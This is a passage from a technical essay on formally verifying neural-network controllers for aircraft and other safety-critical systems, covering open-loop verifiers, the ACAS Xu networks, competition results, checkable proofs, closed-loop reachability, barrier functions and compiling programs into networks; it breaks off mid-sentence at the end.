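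Since 5/3 is still more than 1, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, a method called *branch and bound*. Suppose it splits on the second neuron.

- If the neuron is off, z is at most 1. Then z + 1 lies between −2 and 2, the first ReLU returns something between 0 and 2, and u lies between −1 and 1.
- If the neuron is on, z is at least 1. Then z + 1 is at least 2, so the first neuron is on too, and u = (z + 1) − (z − 1) − 1 = 1.

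Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds for every z from −3 to 3. A verifier could also have gone through all four activation patterns, ruled out the impossible one and checked the other three. Branch and bound needed only one split here because the bounds settled everything else. In a larger network, the verifier splits again wherever the bounds are too loose and stops splitting a branch once they are tight enough. If the network has only a few inputs, splitting the input range often works better than splitting the neurons.

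### Exact encodings and their cost

A developer can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Venus, the verifier that Kouvaros and colleagues used, translates it into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take any value and others only whole numbers. The first neuron of the example controller receives an input between −2 and 4. Let a be its output and let d be a variable that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are:

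a ≥ 0, a ≥ z + 1, a ≤ 4d, a ≤ z + 1 + 2(1 − d)

The neuron is on when d = 1, which forces a = z + 1, and off when d = 0, which forces a = 0. The translator does the same for the second neuron and adds the constraint that u exceeds 1 by a small margin. If the solver shows that no values meet all the constraints, no input can raise the command above 1 by that margin.

Satisfiability solvers instead treat the on-or-off choices as a logic problem and check each partial set of choices with linear arithmetic. NeuralSAT, the verifier presented in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), uses *clause learning*, which records any combination of choices that leads to a contradiction so that the solver does not try it again. In the example controller, it would record that the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. This saves little work with two neurons, but in a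 network with hundreds, the same contradiction could otherwise recur in an enormous number of branches.

None of these methods avoids the basic difficulty. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that verification is *NP-complete* even for ReLU networks with simple upper and lower bounds. You can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

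One member of that family is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C". The puzzle converts easily into a network in which 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(B − A − C) returns 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of such neurons over all clauses is zero exactly when the values solve the puzzle. Two more neurons per variable rule out fractions such as 0.5 as inputs, because ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. These differences are added up over all variables to give a second sum. Deciding whether both sums can be zero together therefore solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

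In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers work only because, within a limited region, the bounds usually determine whether most neurons are active or inactive without a split.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of this research has used the same set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had computed a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation, but at about two gigabytes it was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 fit into about 2.3 megabytes.

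The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

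In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, a verifier named after the ReLU and the simplex algorithm, the standard method for solving linear programs. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats a mismatch between a neuron's input and output as one more violation to repair, and considers the neuron's on and off cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. According to *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019), an earlier method by Pulina and Tacchella had been shown to work on only 20 neurons.

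Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some of the properties, found counterexamples to others and did not finish some queries. Running times ranged from seconds to days. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a more general property, that nearby inputs anywhere in the domain produce nearby outputs. Hains and colleagues report that this worked only for networks with a few dozen neurons.

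Nine years later, the original queries have become easy. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of these tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the published results. Engineers can also now run these checks without a research prototype. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to do so in the company's software, which added the feature in its R2026a release.

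The speed and the 47 counterexamples support the case for proof. Although these networks imitate a table that gives the right answer for each situation, a quarter of the checks fail. Ordinary testing could easily miss such failures. However, even a complete set of proofs would cover only single advisories and would not show that the two aircraft stay apart during an encounter.

### What verifiers can handle now

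The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 30 sets. The main track had 3,373 queries, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94 percent. A selection shows how uneven the results are:

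| Networks | Weights and biases in each | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
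| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Verifiers solved every query on the largest network in the table, partly because some of those queries let only a few pixels vary, but the best tool failed in more than a third of cases on transformers with a two-thousandth as many weights. Difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons can change state within the input region and how tightly the verifier can bound the network's operations.

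These results are very good for controllers with a handful of inputs. The taxiing controller, however, takes camera images. To reduce it to four inputs, the researchers placed a second network in front of it that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

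The two Boeing networks show the same contrast. The smaller one predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle, and triggers a second approach if the probability exceeds 0.75. It has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 situations that had led to a collision in simulation and 50 that had not, and checked whether the decision would stay the same if every input varied by up to a given amount. Each check took Venus under a second. The network's last step is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that Venus cannot handle, so the team had Venus check the input to the sigmoid instead. Because the sigmoid always increases, a probability of at least 0.75 is equivalent to an input of at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

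The larger Boeing network classifies images and has roughly 100,000 neurons. The team tested 20 images with a limit of two hours each. For the smallest pixel variation, Venus proved that all 20 classifications were stable, taking about 42 minutes on average. For a variation ten times larger, it proved six stable, found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on twelve.

Both studies prove *local robustness*, meaning that the network's decision stays the same in a small region around a recorded input. This is stronger evidence than testing the recorded input alone, but the regions do not cover the domain, so the evidence still depends on which situations the team chose. The property may also be wrong. For the largest variation, five of the 50 collision cases failed. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of the changed inputs described situations in which the vehicles would no longer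 have collided, so the changed answer was correct. The ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because they state what the advice should be over a whole range of situations, but somebody has to think of each property, and the ten on the list do not fully specify how the network should behave.

### When a verifier is wrong

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. Invalid or missing counterexamples are less dangerous, since anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it.

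False proofs are more worrying, and the competition can detect only some of them. When two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that claims a violation if it produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof scores the same as a correct one. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the query set's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

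Some sets of problems address this weakness. One consists of logic puzzles converted into networks, so the organisers know the correct answers in advance. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's single incorrect result was on a SoundnessBench problem.

A tool can also report a property as "verified" without having proved it. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". This approach may be useful during development, but it is not a formal method under DO-333, which requires the analysis to be sound.

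### What proofs add to learning assurance

Proof can support learning assurance. In April 2023, EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, on how formal methods could support objectives in the Concept Paper. Their example was a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. Collins also supplied the component-life networks in the competition, and the accompanying queries show what such proofs look like in practice.

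- For stability, a tester can try some small changes to an input, while a proof covers all changes up to a stated size around it.
- For robustness, the Collins queries change between 2 and 16 of the network's input values, by between 5 and 40 percent.
- For intended behaviour, the developer has to show that the network does what its requirements ask. Some Collins queries check that the estimate moves in the right direction when certain inputs rise or fall. Others require the estimate to lie in a stated range whenever the inputs lie in theirs.
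- For data quality, EASA reports that formal and statistical techniques can help with the assessment. But a proof about the finished network cannot show that the recorded bearings resemble the ones in service.

In the competition, seven tools settled all 62 of the Collins queries, producing 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A developer who found those counterexamples before certification could retrain the network or restrict its domain. A good average score would give the developer no reason to do either. EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and more inputs. The example is also a cautious choice, because a mechanic has time to question an estimate used on the ground, while a controller's command takes effect at once.

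### Tool qualification or checkable proofs

A developer who wants to drop some tests because a verifier has proved a property would also have to qualify the verifier. Because the verifier cannot introduce an error into the airplane, it would need only TQL-5 or TQL-4, the less demanding levels in DO-330, but a modern verifier is still difficult to qualify. α,β-CROWN runs on the machine-learning library PyTorch and on graphics processors, and for some problems calls Gurobi, a commercial solver. α,β-CROWN's developers optimise it for speed and revise it frequently. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes direct verification of such verifiers as commonly intractable. Rounding errors in a verifier can also produce a false proof.

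The verifier can instead output a proof that a much smaller program can check. The developer then has to trust only the checker. Isac and colleagues added this ability to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Their method relies on Farkas' lemma, a result in linear algebra. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction. The checker needs only multiplication and addition to check the weights, even though finding them can take a long search.

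The certificate for the example controller is short enough to write out. It proves that no z between −3 and 3 makes u greater than 1. If a and b are the outputs of the two neurons, then u = a − b − 1. The certificate is a tree with one split, on the second neuron, and two leaves.

- In the leaf where the second neuron is on, z is at least 1, so the first neuron must be on as well. The equations are u − a + b = −1, a − z = 1 and b − z = −1. The certificate lists the weights 1, 1 and −1. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight, adds them and obtains u = 1, which contradicts u > 1.
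- In the leaf where the second neuron is off, b = 0 and z is at most 1. The certificate includes a *lemma*: because z + 1 is at most 2, a is at most 2. The first equation then gives u ≤ 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, which is again a contradiction.

The checker also confirms that the two leaves cover both states of the neuron. It needs no record of why the verifier chose that neuron or how many other splits it tried first.

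On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues found that recording proofs lengthened Marabou's running time by 5.7 percent on average, and that checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original query. This small overhead makes the approach attractive, but it was measured on networks of only 300 neurons. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and storing one may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses the size of these proofs, which can contain many lemmas as well as the splits. The proof mode works with only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

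The checker itself must be trustworthy. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it could share some of the verifier's faults. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, so that the checker's own reasoning comes with a proof. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a related approach in Lean, another proof assistant. It includes bound propagation methods that are proved sound, and it can check the bounds exported by an untrusted outside solver. It does not yet reproduce the full search that makes α,β-CROWN effective.

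At present, the tools that score best in VNN-COMP are not the ones with the best evidence of correctness. The competition does not require proofs of unsatisfiability, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Requiring them would matter more for certification than another gain in speed. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in 2026. It had no incorrect results, but few authorities would want to qualify it on that record. If it issued certificates that a small verified program could check, nobody would need to qualify Vibecheck itself.

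A person would still have to review the query. A checker confirms that no input satisfies the constraints it receives, so it would accept a correct proof about the wrong network file, or one that uses a distance in feet when the network's input should be in metres. The reviewer would have to check a few lines of inequalities and the conversion of the network from one format to another, which is far more manageable than reviewing 13,000 weights.

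## The case for proving the whole control loop safe

A short list of inequalities about a network's outputs is easy to review, but it may have little to do with preventing accidents. Whether two aircraft collide depends on their positions over many commands, and physics determines those positions as much as the controller does. Control theorists therefore argue that safety is a property of the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and the physical system acting on each other over time. The proofs described so far are *open-loop*, because they cover a single pass through the network.

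The example controller shows what an open-loop proof can miss. Suppose x measures how far an unstable machine has tilted, and changes at each step according to

x(next) = 1.2x + u

With no command, the tilt grows by 20 percent per step. The controller receives z = −x, so it pushes against the tilt. It gives u = −x when x lies between −1 and 1, and a full command of −1 or 1 otherwise. The command stays within its limits for every x, as required, but the machine's behavior depends on its starting tilt.

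- If x is at most 1, the next tilt is 0.2x, and the machine is almost upright after a few steps.
- If x lies between 1 and 5, the next tilt is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x. From 4.9, the tilt takes 21 steps to fall below 1.
- If x is exactly 5, the tilt stays at 5.
- If x is above 5, the tilt grows. From 5.1 it reaches 8.8 after 20 steps and 152 after 40.

Negative tilts behave the same way. Beyond 5, even the strongest permitted command is too weak, so there is no fault in the network for a verifier to find. The hazard comes from the machine's instability and the actuator's limited strength, which a property of the network does not describe.

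### Carrying sets of states forward

*Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible states and computes every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats this from those states. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every starting state for the number of steps computed. For a tilt between 3 and 4, the command is −1 throughout, so the next set runs from 2.6 to 3.8 and the one after that from 2.12 to 3.56.

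The calculation is harder when the command varies within the set. A tool that bounds the network and the physics separately does not account for the fact that u always pushes against x. If the tilt starts between −1 and 1, the tool bounds u between −1 and 1 and 1.2x between −1.2 and 1.2, so its bound on the next tilt is −2.2 to 2.2. Two steps later the bound has grown to about ±5.4, beyond the point of no return, although the true tilt is by then within 0.01 of zero.

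Better tools preserve this connection by bounding the command with a formula in x. Here the formula is u = −x, which gives the correct next tilt of 0.2x. For larger systems, the tool CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with *Taylor models* (polynomials with an interval added to cover their error) of the physics.

Some over-estimate remains at every step, and it accumulates. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) presents an interval-based method that analysed a platoon with 200 state variables in 2.4 seconds, compared with 71 minutes for POLAR, an established tool. But the method could not settle several standard problems with long time horizons, because its over-estimates grew too large. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that the problem is worse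 for controllers that update more often. These controllers usually perform better, but the analysis needs more steps to cover each second and can prove less of the state space safe. A developer could therefore make the proof easier by having the controller update less often, though it would usually control less well.

The proof also covers only the time steps analyzed. Suppose the machine falls over when its tilt exceeds 6, and the tilt starts at 5.01. An analysis of 20 steps would correctly show that the tilt stays below 5.4 over those steps, but the machine falls over at step 26.

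### What reachability tools can verify now

Developers of these tools compare them each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly, unranked competition that is the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 problems. CORA first runs random simulations and, if one of them breaks the requirement, confirms the violation with reachability analysis. Otherwise it attempts a proof. Across 23 variants of the problems, it proved the requirement in 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided.

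| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA's result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
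| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |
| Simple model of an airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation found | 7 s |

The quadrotor result is an advance because earlier tools struggled with this kind of problem. When *POLAR-Express* (2023) compared tools on a quadrotor problem, one failed after five hours without completing a step, and two others failed within three steps. The robot results suggest that training matters as much as the tool. The developers trained the second controller on whole sets of states instead of single points, and its proof took less than a hundredth of the time needed for the first.

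However, the proofs cover only seconds of operation and usually start from a small region. For the pole on a cart, CORA needed a starting set cut to 40 percent of its original width in each of four dimensions, or less than 3 percent of its original volume. In the docking problem, the spacecraft behaved well in simulation, but the computed set grew too large to prove anything.

Like network verifiers, these tools may be wrong. *POLAR-Express* reports soundness problems with the 2023 version of CORA on two test problems. On one, CORA's computed sets, and even its simulations, disagreed with those of the other tools. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged all four of the 2026 tools repeatable. Repeatability helps others check the results, but it does not show that the calculations are sound.

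### Conditions that hold for all time

*Barrier functions* avoid the time limit. Instead of following the system step by step, the developer looks for a boundary that it can never cross. For the tilting machine, suppose the starting tilt is at most 4 in either direction and the machine falls over beyond 6. A suitable barrier function is B(x) = 4.5 − |x|, because it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) is at least 0 for every starting state.
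2. B(x) is negative for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) is at least 0, then B(x(next)) is at least 0 too.

The first two are obvious. For the third, a tilt of at most 1 becomes at most 0.2 after one step, and a tilt between 1 and 4.5 becomes at most 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 = 4.4. So a machine that starts inside the boundary is still inside after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

Physical systems change continuously, so the third condition normally concerns a rate of change. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state it for a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u:

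∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there. B may therefore fall while the system is well inside the boundary, but it must not fall at the boundary, where B = 0.

A barrier shows that the machine won't fall over, but not that it will return upright. To prove that, the developer needs a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that decreases at every step. |x| works here because it is zero only when the machine is upright and decreases whenever 0 < |x| < 5. It stops decreasing at |x| = 5, where control fails.

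A proof that uses either kind of function holds only if the equations describe the machine correctly, and someone must first find the function. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to act as B. A learner proposes the function, a verifier looks for states that break the conditions, and the learner adds those states to its training data and tries again. The example's barrier is a small ReLU network, 4.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

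Checking a trained barrier takes a lot of computation. A simple approach is to test the conditions on a fine grid and allow for what happens between the points, but for a system with six state variables, a grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹² points. Henzinger and colleagues used a specialised verifier to check barriers for a six-variable system in which one satellite approaches another. The verifier took 50 seconds for a barrier with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers, but had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16. Fink and colleagues consider barriers attractive for continuous tasks at CERN, such as temperature regulation, but say that finding valid ones for large networks is an open research problem.

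### Proving the envelope first

For many systems, control engineers already have safety proofs that don't involve a neural network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses these proofs. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that permits a range of safe commands in each state. An envelope for the tilting machine could permit any command between −1 and 1 that keeps the next tilt within 4.5. When the machine is upright, any command in that range is allowed. At a tilt of 4 the command must be −0.3 or lower, and at 4.5 it must be −0.9 or lower.

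*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving that such a rule is safe. Its programs combine a controller's choices with differential equations for the physics, and the formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of program α. Teuber and colleagues illustrate it with a car approaching another car that travels at constant speed. In each cycle of the program, the controller picks an acceleration that the envelope permits, and then the cars move for at most T seconds. The cycle can repeat any number of times. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits other accelerations only when the gap and the relative speed meet certain conditions. The theorem is that the gap stays positive after every run, however long the trip.

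The method then has four steps.

1. An engineer proves the envelope safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or takes a proof from earlier work. The proof depends on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every repetition.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the commands allowed in it.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's command breaks the formula.
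4. If there is no such state, the network only ever does what the envelope permits, so the safety proof applies to the network as well.

The verifier never has to analyse the physics and the network together, so it avoids the over-estimates that grow when reachability analysis combines them. A developer who retrains the network has to repeat only the third step. The guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that the differential equations are right and that the controller runs at least once every T seconds.

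Ordinary verifiers accept only linear inequalities, but the formulas for the car contain squares because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into linear queries. A reported counterexample may be an artefact of the straight lines, so Mosaic examines the region around it where the activation pattern stays the same. The network is a linear formula there, so an exact solver can check the original curved condition with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. On the collision-avoidance networks, expanding the formulas directly could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

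The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons. That is small, but they report that related methods for proving safety over unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. They attribute the shortage of further case studies to how few available neural controllers are safe over unlimited time.

### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

The ten properties that researchers usually check on the ACAS Xu networks concern single advisories, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks prevent collisions. They made the problem as easy as they could for the networks by assuming that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the pilot's own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They defined a collision as the aircraft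 coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all collision states into about 1.27 million groups by position, heading, speed and previous advisory, and for each group computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, kept only the ones that produced the right advisory, and repeated the process. If no earlier states remained, no encounter could end in that group of collisions. If the remaining states reached a distance of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system first becomes active, Bak and Tran had found an encounter that the networks fail to resolve.

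One method rounds the state to a grid before giving it to a network, which keeps the number of cases finite. The computer then only has to run the network on each grid point, so the method works for a network of any size or type. The proof applies to the system with rounding, and any collision found in that system has to be replayed on the original networks to confirm it.

The search found confirmed collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the networks advise a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes within range, but the pilot's aircraft is too slow to avoid it. A property such as "turn when an aircraft approaches from straight ahead" could hold in this encounter without preventing the collision. In another, the pilot's aircraft is already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turn it back into the other's path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the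 advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the measured angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft has barely moved.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. One proof, which took about a minute, applies only when the pilot's aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the other aircraft at 185. A second proof applies when the pilot's aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the other aircraft at any speed up to 1,200. It covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. Neither result has much practical use, since the first covers a single pair of speeds and few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second (about 680 miles per hour), the minimum for the second. Both proofs also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft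 approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Simulation had been the usual way to evaluate these networks, and earlier work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. Each batch contained about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but there was only about one collision in 21 million encounters when the vertical separation was closing. In every simulated level-flight collision, the pilot's aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found one at 882. The kind of statistical evidence that learning assurance relies on would have made these networks look much safer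 at high speed than they are.

Teuber and colleagues studied a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. An envelope for this problem already existed, so they could try to prove safety for an unlimited period of time. Their analysis covered encounters with another aircraft in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below and 6 to 40 seconds away. Like the earlier proof of the envelope, it left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

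| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
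| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network advises the pilot to climb and then reverses the advice, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two safe results took about 20 minutes each, and one needed Mosaic's exact check to rule out false counterexamples. Both results depend on the other aircraft flying level. A partial search in which it could climb or descend found counterexamples in these two cases as well.

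ARCH-COMP includes a smaller version of this problem, which covers ten seconds of flight and a range of starting altitudes only four feet wide. If the pilot always responds in the worst permitted way, CORA finds violations for three of the four starting climb rates. None of these networks is the system used on aircraft, but researchers had proved many open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks before anyone showed that the networks allow collisions.

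### When the model is wrong

The main objection to closed-loop proofs is that the real machine may not follow the equations used in the proof. If the tilt grows by 25 percent per step instead of 20, the point of no return moves from 5 to 4. A machine that starts at 4.4, inside the boundary it was proved never to cross, then falls over. The proof is still correct for the equations, but an error of about 4 percent in one coefficient means that its guarantee no longer applies to the machine. A faulty sensor can be worse. If it is stuck at zero, the command is always zero and the tilt grows from any starting point.

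Seemingly minor modelling choices can also change the result. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, while the other tools model updates at fixed intervals. The results differed on two of the 12 problems.

Control engineers usually handle model errors by adding an unknown disturbance w to the model, so that x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, and requiring a proof for every w between −0.2 and 0.2. The barrier then has to move in to 4, where 1.2 × 4 − 1 + 0.2 = 4. The proof also covers the coefficient error, which adds at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 inside the new boundary, but it applies to a range one-fifth smaller than the original.

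Pessimistic models can also reveal problems that don't show up in average performance. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in random wind. The network performed very well in trials, but when they allowed for the worst wind within the stated limits, they found it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

This reply works when engineers can measure how wrong the model might be, as they often can for wind, mass or actuator strength, but it is much weaker for cameras. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed the aircraft taxiing controller, again replacing the camera's image with a generated one, of only 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They acknowledge that there is no established way to describe mathematically the images a real camera might produce. Without such a description, there is no obvious way to choose a disturbance that covers the difference between the generated and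 real images.

Another reply is to keep checking the certificate during operation. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that measures the current state, computes every state the system could reach within a short time, and checks the barrier conditions only there. This requires the limits of the commands but not the controller. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning so that a backup can take over. Because each prediction starts from a fresh measurement, errors in the model build up over seconds instead of a whole flight.

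In the satellite example, the monitor checked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per check on average, while the controller updated every 100 milliseconds. It also found violations in the barrier that the offline verifier had neither proved nor disproved in two hours. It flagged 5 of 323 simulated runs with a four-second lookahead and 164 with a 20-second lookahead.

The monitor only partly answers the objection, because it still depends on the sensors and predicts with a model. Its guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next observation, and an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not show that every check will. Checks take longest near the barrier's boundary, where the monitor may have many regions to examine and the backup has the least time to act.

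## The case for compiling a program into a network

Learning assurance, network proofs and closed-loop analysis usually start with trained weights. In a compiled network, a translation procedure instead computes the weights from a program that people have written and reviewed.

Compiling a program into a network restores the link between requirements and code that DO-178C requires and training breaks. The program serves as the low-level requirement and the weights as the object code, which reviewers can accept without reading line by line if they can trust the translation. An engineer can recalculate any compiled weight, as with a conventional control gain, and testers can measure MC/DC on the program's decisions. The program specifies the output for every input, so nobody has to devise a list of properties, as researchers did for the ACAS Xu networks. There are also no training examples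 that could be mislabelled or unrepresentative.

The developer still has to show that the program is correct, which the existing rules cover, and that translating it into a network preserved its meaning. A single proof about the translation procedure could establish the second point for every program the procedure accepts.

### Seven numbers from three branches

To translate the limiter, a translator first checks that its three straight-line branches meet, which they do: neighbouring branches both give −1 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1. It then starts with the constant from the leftmost branch and adds a neuron at each boundary, weighted by the change in slope. For any program of this kind with boundaries t₁ to tₙ, a flat leftmost branch of height c and slope changes d₁ to dₙ, the result is

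u = c + d₁·ReLU(z − t₁) + … + dₙ·ReLU(z − tₙ)

For the limiter, this formula gives the example controller, and each of its seven numbers has a source:

| Number | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final constant | −1 | The value returned when z is below −1 |
| Bias of the first neuron | 1 | The boundary at −1, with its sign reversed |
| Output weight of the first neuron | 1 | The slope rises from 0 to 1 |
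| Bias of the second neuron | −1 | The boundary at 1, with its sign reversed |
| Output weight of the second neuron | −1 | The slope falls from 1 to 0 |
| Two input weights | 1 and 1 | The translation rule, which always uses 1 |

Tracing also shows what a change affects. If the actuator's range shrinks to ±0.8, only the two biases and the final constant change, whereas retraining could change all seven numbers.

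### Minimum, maximum and tables

Control programs often use minimum and maximum, and one ReLU is enough to choose between two values:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

ReLU(a − b) returns the difference if a is larger than b and zero otherwise. Inside a deeper network, the ReLU layer must also preserve the sign of b, so the compiler represents b as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The tracing records must show that the two extra neurons come from a translation rule rather than a line of the program.

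The limiter can also be written as max(−1, min(z, 1)). Applying the two rules gives

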